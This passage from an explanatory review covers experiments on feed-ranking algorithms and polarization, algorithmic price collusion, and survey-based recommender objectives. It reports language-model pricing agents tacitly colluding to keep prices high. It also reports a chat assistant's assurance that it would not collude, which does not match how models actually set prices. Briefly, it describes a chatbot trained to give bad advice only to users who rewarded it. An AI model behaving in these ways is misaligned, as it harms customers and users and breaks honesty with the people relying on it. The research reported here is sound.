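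The table also supports this. On policy priorities and Ukraine's president, the people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to the people who had been using it all along, as they would if seven weeks were enough to catch up. But the two groups had initially chosen different feeds, and people who pick a chronological feed tend to be older, more educated and keener on hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. The experiment also had no group that switched to the algorithm and then back, which would have been the most direct test of whether the effect lasts.

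If the explanation is right, the results from X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed, and leaving the ranked feed on X had no effect either. Their null result therefore leaves open whether Facebook's algorithm had already influenced its users. Finding out would require a comparable test of turning the algorithm on at Facebook.

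Experiments in which people give up a platform provide some indirect support. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving removes the posts of followed accounts, which a chronological feed would keep, but it also removes everything else on the platform, so such experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking.

The platforms differ in other ways that could matter. X is more political than most social media, and in 2023 its algorithm favored conservative content. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while posts from news organizations made up 26.7% and 11.3%. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push some people left and others right without changing the average. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects they found are specific to one platform at one time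 and may depend on its owner's preferences. Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022, although they cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016.

The surveys also covered different topics. The clearest effects on X concerned current events, such as the Trump investigations. Both teams measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect on it.

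### Moving only the hostile posts

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. They used a language model to count how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed. Earlier researchers had identified these attitudes as threats to democracy, and they include hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The team classed posts with at least four as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

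The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted the X feed and reordered it before the user saw it. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. The changes began after three days of unaltered feeds and ran for a week in the summer of 2024.

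Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table shows the differences from the control groups:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, measured inside the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, measured inside the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
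| Sadness, measured inside the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues note that Americans' feelings toward the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. Two degrees sounds like a lot by that comparison partly because the national average moves slowly. The confidence intervals for the day after the experiment nearly reach zero, with nearest bounds of 0.15 and −0.17. Nobody measured how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted, and by the final survey the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

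The experiment's results are more convincing because adding and removing the same kind of post had opposite effects. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But all participants used X on a desktop computer, identified as Democrats or Republicans, and had feeds with at least 5% political content. People who rarely see politics might react differently, or have too few hostile posts to remove.

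These results help explain why affective polarization did not change in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. X's algorithm replaced news with activism and entertainment, which might have diluted any effect of hostile posts. Turning an algorithm on or off is therefore a poor test of whether a particular kind of post does harm.

Platforms also appear able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. Neither experiment found significant changes in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement-based ranker may therefore promote hostile posts mostly because they are political.

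### Twenty minutes of recommended videos

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a site they built to look like YouTube, with real videos and edited versions of real recommendations. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments, then excluded about 1,800 who had taken part before or barely used the site.

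The first three experiments tested *filter bubbles*, in which a system keeps recommending videos that agree with the last one. After an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, participants chose their next video from four recommendations, and repeated this for up to five videos. Half of them saw recommendations split evenly between the two sides, while for the rest, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

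The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos among their choices rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 for conservatives. Some moderates' viewing time rose or fell by 5 to 7 minutes. But opinions on the policy hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. In the third experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 toward the conservative end, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Almost everyone else showed no detectable change.

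The slant may have been too weak to do more. A 12-point change means it altered about one choice in eight, and a 6-point change about one in seventeen, so most people watched much the same mix of videos either way. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by giving people no choice. It tested *rabbit holes*, in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme, by showing some participants a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and others a sequence that stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no effect on opinions. The side the videos took did modestly affect moderates, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

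When Liu and colleagues checked YouTube's actual recommendations, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But they collected the recommendations without using anyone's viewing history, so the results were not personalized. They also can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible minority, effects over months or years, or radicalization by YouTube before it changed its recommendations in 2019. People may also be easier to persuade on subjects they have thought less about than the two policy debates tested, which are familiar to most Americans.

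### Posts that both groups see

All of these experiments compare people who used different feeds on the same platform, or different selections from the same stock of videos. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the experiments miss another effect of ranking. People who post learn which messages spread, and over time they produce more of them. This change in the supply affects everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed.

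Suppose that without ranking by engagement, 10 of every 100 political posts on a platform would be hostile. After years of ranking, writers have learned that hostility gets attention, and the number has risen to 30. A chronological feed now shows 30 hostile posts out of 100, and the ranked feed shows 35. An experiment that compares the two feeds will find a difference of 5 posts, although ranking is responsible for 25. It misses the other 20 because both groups see them. A larger experiment would only make the estimate of 5 more precise.

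The treatment also affects the control group, a problem statisticians call *interference*. Moving a few thousand people to another feed also barely changes what writers are rewarded for, because almost all of their audience still uses the ranked feed.

The political scientist Kevin Munger made a similar argument about the Meta experiments, writing that audience feedback's influence on the people who produce content is "by far the largest effect". Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, accepts the findings of the exposure experiments but thinks they missed the main way social media changes politics, which is by changing how politicians, journalists and movements compete to be heard. In his view, threats, enemies and broken taboos are the easiest ways to win attention. Liu and colleagues concede that they held the supply of videos fixed and that creators respond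 to incentives.

The argument explains how small effects in experiments could coexist with a large effect on public debate, but it doesn't show that the large effect exists. Some evidence supports a large effect, including Facebook's internal warnings that publishers and parties were turning to outrage after the 2018 ranking change, and research Narayanan cites on politicians who became less civil as uncivil posts drew more attention.

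*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. The study covers over 3.4 million tweets by all candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and Trump's impeachment got much more engagement than tweets about the issues voters cared about most, such as the economy and health care. Yet candidates mostly tweeted about the voters' issues, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. This seems to be partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate returns to the same divisive subject. Ramaswamy and Bailey also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because they have to answer to voters.

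The two sets of findings are compatible, because a candidate can talk about health care every day in an increasingly hostile tone. Candidates may also be unusual, since people who earn a living from views have no voters to answer to and more reason to post what gets views. The supply of posts could also become more hostile without any individual changing, if hostile writers gained followers and kept posting while others lost interest and stopped.

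To measure how ranking affects what people post, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another, then compare those communities' posts. Platforms sometimes change the ranking for everyone at once, but an election or a war may begin in the same month, which makes it hard to attribute a change in posts to the new ranking.

### Did any ranker learn to change opinions?

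Feeds changed people's opinions in some of these experiments, but none of the experiments shows that a system learned to change opinions because doing so raised its score. Simulated recommenders can learn to do this. To show it on a real platform, researchers would need evidence that the changed opinions led to more engagement later, and that the ranker selected posts because of that effect.

The experiment on X comes closest, since turning on the algorithm both raised engagement and shifted opinions. But posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people may have used X more simply because the posts were more engaging. The political shift could then be a side effect of promoting popular posts, many of them by conservative activists. Even a myopic ranker can cause this kind of unplanned drift.

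People can also change their opinions without changing their preferences about what to read. For example, someone can change their mind about the Trump investigations and still want the same mix of posts. The best evidence of a preference shift on X is that people chose to follow more conservative accounts, but some may have followed them only because they learned the accounts existed.

In the other experiments that changed opinions, researchers chose what people saw, so the results show how people respond to certain content but not how a ranker would learn to use that response. Piccardi and colleagues' results give a little evidence about whether polarizing people increases engagement. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of what they viewed, against 4.5% in the control group, and reposted 1.1%, against 0.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A platform that tests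 rankers on millions of users could detect much smaller gains, so the experiment can't rule out an incentive to polarize. It also can't separate the effect of colder feelings on engagement from the effect of the posts themselves.

A better test would split similar users between two rankers that differ only in how far ahead they optimize, run for several months, and survey the users' opinions and tastes before and after. Platforms already do part of this when they test long-horizon rankers, and adding the surveys would show whether the users who came back more often had also changed their minds.

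## Pricing algorithms: harm when the objective is exactly what the firm wants

A shop that wants profit can tell its pricing software to maximize profit, whereas a platform that maximizes engagement is using a proxy for what it wants. If the pricing software succeeds and customers pay more than they would in a competitive market, the shop still gets what it wanted. Pricing is therefore a good test of whether "misalignment" is the right word when a system serves its owner and harms other people.

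### How rivals can keep prices high without talking

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. When both charge a high price, either one can earn more for a day by undercutting the other, and repeated undercutting drives prices down. Prices stop falling at the *competitive price*, where neither shop can gain that day by changing its own price alone. Both would earn more at the *monopoly price*, the price a single owner of both shops would choose.

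Economists measure how far firms have escaped competition with the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each shop would earn $100 a day under competition and $150 at the monopoly price, but actually earns $140, the profit gain is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8. The shops get 80% of the extra profit available from not competing.

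Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could reach such profits by themselves. In their simulated market, two firms set prices at the same moment, over and over, and each unit costs them 1 to supply. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

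where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 accounts for customers who buy from neither firm. For every 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22 at the competitive price of 1.47 and about 34 at the monopoly price of 1.92.

A firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while its rival's price stays the same earns about 41 in that period, a gain of 7. But if the rival retaliates and both firms then charge the competitive price for one period, the firm that cut its price loses 12. A firm that expects retaliation and cares about the next period will therefore not cut its price. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices above the competitive level in this way without any agreement.

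### Algorithms that learn to retaliate

The algorithms in the experiment used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with an entry for every price it could set after every pair of previous prices, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimated the profit from setting that price, including later profit. After every period the algorithm corrected one entry:

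new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, set at 0.95, is how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's. The algorithms picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices.

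Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. To check whether retaliation was holding prices up, they let the algorithms settle and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

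Two further tests support this explanation. When δ was only 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the algorithms could not remember past prices, since an algorithm without memory can't punish a rival for undercutting. Low profits after undercutting reduce its estimated value in the algorithms' tables, so they can learn to avoid it without any concept of a threat.

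*Learning to Charge More* (2025), however, describes firms using Q-learning whose prices can stay above the competitive level forever without any punishment, and points out that tests for retaliation would miss them. A regulator who looks only for retaliation would therefore clear some software that overcharges customers.

### Doubts about the simulations

With typical settings, the Q-learning algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if they set a price every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, and a firm could train its software in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

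Real markets are also less orderly. The profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random. These are substantial reductions, but prices stayed above the competitive level in every case.

The choice of algorithm may matter more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is important or widespread in actual pricing. According to *Learning to Charge More*, earlier research found that algorithms price competitively if they also estimate what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose.

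Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a method called UCB. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the highest level allowed. Simulations can show that pricing software may learn to avoid competition, but how often this happens depends on which software firms have installed, and firms seldom disclose that.

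### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, which gives economists an unusually detailed record. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public list shows which stations use it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behavior.

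*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, explains the method. The team tracked how often each station changed its price and how it responded to rivals, crude oil prices and the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

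Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have better managers. To isolate the software's effect, the team used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, assuming that a brand's headquarters encourages adoption for reasons unrelated to any one station. They estimated that adoption raised *margins*, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average.

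Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at the lone stations too, so the result suggests that it weakened competition.

A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues contains more detail, although it used a slightly different test for adoption and put the average rise at 9%. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase. Prices rose by 4 cents a liter in these markets, so a 38% increase in the margin added little to what drivers paid.

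The study can't show what the software was doing. Nobody knows whether neighboring stations had bought the same product, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company they mention. Still, the rise occurred only where all rivals had adopted the software, it came after a year's delay, and stations matched price cuts faster. Together, these findings are hard to explain if the software left competition unchanged.

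### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each firm in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In every period, the model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention retaliation or suggest avoiding price wars.

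Within 300 periods the two models were charging well above the competitive price. How far above depended on wording in their instructions that looked harmless. When the instructions repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically sells more.

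Some of the models' notes included avoiding price wars as a goal. To test whether such statements affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

This method would not work on a table of Q-learning estimates, and it makes language models easier to study than other pricing software. Someone reading the notes might still miss a problem, since only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. The instructions that produced the highest prices also seemed to discourage price cuts even when the model's notes did not mention price wars.

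Newer models have not removed the tendency. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, average profit was 27.19, against 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The profit gain was

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43

They also found that what a chat assistant tells a seller can differ from how a model sets prices. When asked in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, ChatGPT said it would not. Several honest merchants could each get that assurance, let language models set their prices, and end up with high prices that none of them intended.

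### Do differences between models protect customers?

In these experiments, each firm usually ran the same model. Real competitors may use different ones, which could make coordination harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and a few other systems. "Patient" sellers in their experiments had instructions to maximize profit over a long period:

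| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Different goals and unequal information brought prices down, while a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed.

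Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT had no profit gain because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers.

On average, markets with mixed models had about the same profit gain as markets with a single model, but profits depended on which models took part. Gemini tended to raise the market price, and its rivals charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator who punished the firm that led prices upward would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

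How a firm connects a model to the market also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that models could keep prices high when they were given the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved toward the competitive level when models were given only summaries of their own past profits and updated their pricing every 25 periods. Someone who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

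Language models from different companies can coordinate too, which weakens the hope that competition between AI companies will protect customers. These results don't establish how the models will behave in actual shops, where costs change and sellers come and go.

### Software that rival landlords share

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements. If two sellers agree on a price and program their software to charge it, they break the law, as some sellers of posters on Amazon did. But *Learning to Charge More* explains that firms can generally reach high prices lawfully if they never communicate. Clark and Ershov add that in most jurisdictions a firm doesn't violate competition law just by deciding on its own to use pricing software.

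RealPage's rent-setting software raised a different issue, because competing landlords supplied it with data. Tenants brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. The settlement required a judge's approval, and RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

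Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one seller could see less data than another, and they regard this as support for the theory behind this case. On the other side, Fisher (2025) notes some evidence that pricing algorithms make rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. A rule aimed at shared private data could keep much of this benefit while removing one route to coordination, but it would not stop algorithms from learning to coordinate from public prices.

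### A different price for each customer

*Personalized pricing* uses information about customers to set the price each one is charged, and it can harm them even when no rival is involved. Suppose a store pays $6 for an item that one shopper values at $14 and another at $11. If it must charge both the same price, its most profitable choice is $11, which earns $10 from two sales and leaves the first shopper paying $3 less than they were willing to. If it can charge them $14 and $11, that $3 goes to the store instead.

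Suppose instead that the second shopper values the item at only $9. The best single price is then $14, which earns $8 from one sale, and the second shopper doesn't buy. Personal prices of $14 and $9 would earn $11 and let both buy. Personalized pricing can therefore let more people buy, as well as extract more money from shoppers. The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues cites experiments in which personalized pricing raised a firm's profits and benefited most customers.

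*Experimental pricing* varies prices, sometimes at random, to learn how demand responds. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and partner organizations reported that volunteers who checked the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service, saw different prices, with gaps of up to 23% on some items. Instacart said that the tests were random and did not use personal data, and it ended them later that month. A shopper who pays more in a random test is unlucky, but the store has not used what it knows about them to estimate how much they would pay.

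Since November 2025, New York law has required most businesses that use an algorithm to set prices from a customer's personal data to display a notice saying so. The notice would not be required for prices set in a random test or for prices that two petrol stations reach through tacit collusion.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying what it called "surveillance pricing" in July 2024, when it ordered companies that supply pricing tools to hand over information. The FTC's preliminary findings used material from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, according to The Record. The findings, released in January 2025 (FTC, 2025), established that suppliers can use a wide range of personal data to influence the price someone sees, but did not measure how often customers pay more as a result. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from the release and argued that staff should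 finish the study first. He quoted a passage in the report acknowledging that there was more to learn about effects on prices.

In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would warn companies that hiding their use of personal data to set prices could break the law on unfair or deceptive practices (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*). TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* reports that the commission said it had no authority to ban personalized pricing outright. On October 28, 2026, the commission ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a new study (FTC, 2026). Because these companies charge customers directly, their records could show what the earlier findings did not.

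Disclosure helps a customer who can shop elsewhere, but it is less useful to someone who needs a flight tomorrow on a route with one airline, or who sees the same notice on every site. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* recommends that the commission also limit harmful uses of personal data.

### Whose interests count?

Pricing software that raises profit, like the feed that maximizes clicks, passes on Task Reliability but can fail on Social Judiciousness. Describing the software as aligned with the firm and harmful to its customers is clearer than simply calling it "misaligned".

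Two of the cases above are closer to ordinary misalignment. Lee's GPT sellers charged so much that they hurt themselves as well as their customers. The honest merchants described by Fish and colleagues wanted profit, but presumably would not have accepted every means of getting it. Their software would meet the objective they wrote down and still act against their intentions.

A shop isn't obliged to have its software charge the lowest price the shop can afford. Societies let firms pursue profit partly because competition usually forces them to earn it by offering better goods or lower prices. In this sense, profit is a proxy for serving customers. Tacit collusion makes profit a bad proxy, much as clickbait made clicks a bad proxy for enjoyment. The misspecified objective is then society's rather than the firm's, and the firm has little reason to correct it.

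The firm's interests can reasonably come first, within limits that protect customers and the wider market. When pricing algorithms coordinate, the limit should protect competition across the market, because no customer can tell from a single price that anything is wrong. When a seller uses personal data to set prices, the customer's own interest deserves more weight, because the seller may be exploiting that person's urgency or lack of alternatives.

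Pricing gives mixed support to the view that systems that never converse are a central and neglected case for alignment research. The petrol stations provide some of the best field evidence that such systems can harm people while doing their job. The harm comes from several systems learning together, so testing one system at a time would miss it. But economists found most of this evidence, and competition authorities are already acting on part of the problem. Alignment researchers would contribute most by working on learning methods that don't drift into coordination.

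People who want alignment research to concentrate on language models can point out that the newest pricing systems are language models. Research on whether a model's assurances match its behavior, or whether its written plans explain its actions, applies directly to these systems. It would not cover the older software that sets prices at petrol stations, which economists and regulators would still have to deal with.

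The view that chat assistants and systems that never converse pose the same problem fits pricing least well, because the harm comes from a conflict of interest rather than from quick reactions that people later regret. A driver who pays 4 cents more per liter knows they want cheaper petrol, but the software serves the seller. A shopping agent trained to favor its developer's advertisers would create the same conflict in conversation, and longer-term feedback would not resolve it if the developer still put the advertisers first.

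## Can human judgments replace engagement as the objective?

A feed that stops maximizing engagement needs another objective to maximize. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories a recommender should show. Developers of chat assistants had a similar problem because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so they trained the assistants on human judgments.

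Platforms and researchers have tried several ways of using human judgments to rank feeds. They predict how users would answer a survey, score posts against written values, let users describe the feed they want, or favor posts that opposing groups both approve of.

### Predicting survey answers

In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube said it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Most people never answer such a survey, so the company trained a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. This model serves the same purpose as a chat assistant's reward model, and YouTube checks its predictions against answers kept out of the training.

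Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model for short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the probability of a favorable answer from the main ranker's existing predictions and some other data. This probability becomes one more input to the ranking score, where it gives likely matches a modest boost and lowers poor ones.

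When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, favorable survey ratings rose by 5.4%, unfavorable ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

People who judge a chat assistant's answers usually compare two of them, but a viewer sees one video at a time, so platforms have to use grades. YouTube and Meta reduce inconsistency in the grades by sorting them into two classes. Viewers also judge videos for themselves, so the platform can learn individual tastes, which a paid rater could not supply. But a system that learns from each user's own ratings can also learn each user's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that did this, giving bad advice only to the users who rewarded it.

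### Few answers, and not from everyone

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views therefore produce a million records of what people watched but fewer than 100 answers.

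If engineers trained a single model on both viewing records and questionnaire answers, the viewing records would outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters inside Kuaishou's ranker. They then adapted direct preference optimization, a method for training language models, to move the main ranking toward videos that satisfied viewers. The standard method keeps a model close to a fixed earlier copy of itself. Kuaishou's ranker updates continuously, so a fixed copy would soon be out of date, and they used the part trained on questionnaires instead. Satisfaction improved in live tests, and Kuaishou now uses their method.

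The people who answer may also differ from the people who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 9,000 light users about a video. Of the heavy users, 5% answer, and 80% of those who answer like the video. Of the light users, 1% answer, and 40% of those who answer like it. That gives 50 answers from heavy users and 90 from light users, and 76 of the 140 (54%) are favorable. If the answers represent each group fairly, the true figure for all 10,000 people is 44%.

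The platform can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate. An answer from a heavy user then stands for 20 people and one from a light user for 100, which brings the estimate back to 44%. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, uses a more elaborate version of this correction, based on age, region, time on the platform and past activity. But weighting can't correct for anything the platform doesn't record. For example, if bored light users ignore the survey and pleased ones answer it, the 40% is itself too high.

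The timing of a survey also affects who gets asked. Kuaishou asks people only after they have watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it misses those who swipe away at once, who may have liked the video least. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, including after videos that people had skipped. Developers who hire raters for a chat assistant have less trouble with missing answers, because the raters are paid to judge whatever they are given.

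### When the predictor becomes the target

A ranker that sorts by predicted satisfaction tends to pick videos that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate videos would each satisfy 60% of viewers, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The video with the highest prediction will score about 76% on average, but it will satisfy only 60% of viewers. With more candidates, the error in the top prediction would be larger.

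Chat assistants have the same problem, and developers limit it by penalizing an assistant that drifts too far from its earlier version. Platforms limit it by giving the predictor only a small influence on the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues add a fixed boost to a video's ranking score if the predicted probability of a favorable answer is above 0.76. They leave the score unchanged between 0.38 and 0.76, and below 0.38 they subtract a penalty that grows as the probability falls. A video predicted at 0.99 gets the same boost as one at 0.77, so the ranker gains little from the predictor's most extreme errors.

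Even so, they set the thresholds expecting about one in five boosted videos not to deserve the boost, and about two in five demoted videos not to deserve the demotion.

The best check on a new ranking is to survey people again about the videos it picks, as Meta did in its test on Reels. Held-out survey answers like YouTube's are a weaker check because they cover videos that the existing ranking chose. An assistant in training can write any text that its reward model overrates, whereas a ranker can only choose among existing videos. This restriction limits the damage from the predictor's errors until creators learn what the predictor scores highly and make more of it.

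### Which question does the company ask?

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. They wanted to know which one best helped to forecast whether a person would come back the next day:

| Information used in the forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behavior and other records only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
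| Plus how well the video matched the person's interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how likely the person was to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

The question about time comes closest to asking whether the video was good for the viewer, but it did not improve the forecast. The company's researchers built the last question into the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%.

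Users evidently saw fewer videos they disliked. But they answer the question by predicting their own engagement, so compulsive viewing would also score well. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish that users benefit in the longer term.

A survey question that fails to predict return visits might still increase them when a platform ranks by the answers. Meta's Reels model uses the question about interests, and the company reports that this raised retention. A company that judges survey questions only by how well they predict return visits might therefore reject one that would have benefited both its users and itself.

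None of these surveys would detect a slow change in someone's tastes. Li and colleagues deliberately ask about the immediate experience of the current video, and a person whose tastes the feed has changed would sincerely say they were satisfied.

### Scoring posts against written values

Some developers of chat assistants write down principles and have a language model judge answers by them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* does something similar for feeds on X. It uses 19 basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. GPT-4o reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

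w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the strength of a value in the post and w is the user's weight for it. Suppose a woman sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post about volunteering that scores 5 on caring gets 5 points. A boastful post about a promotion, with 6 on achievement and 4 on power, gets 3 − 4 = −1. A bus timetable expresses none of these values, so it gets 0 and lands between them.

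The researchers checked the labels on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model was therefore about as reliable as one human rater, though an error of nearly one point is large on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognize the result. In one experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more than one.

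People can recognize a feed without preferring it. Nobody in these experiments used the new feed for more than one session, and the paper calls for longer studies to find out whether people would choose it over the usual one.

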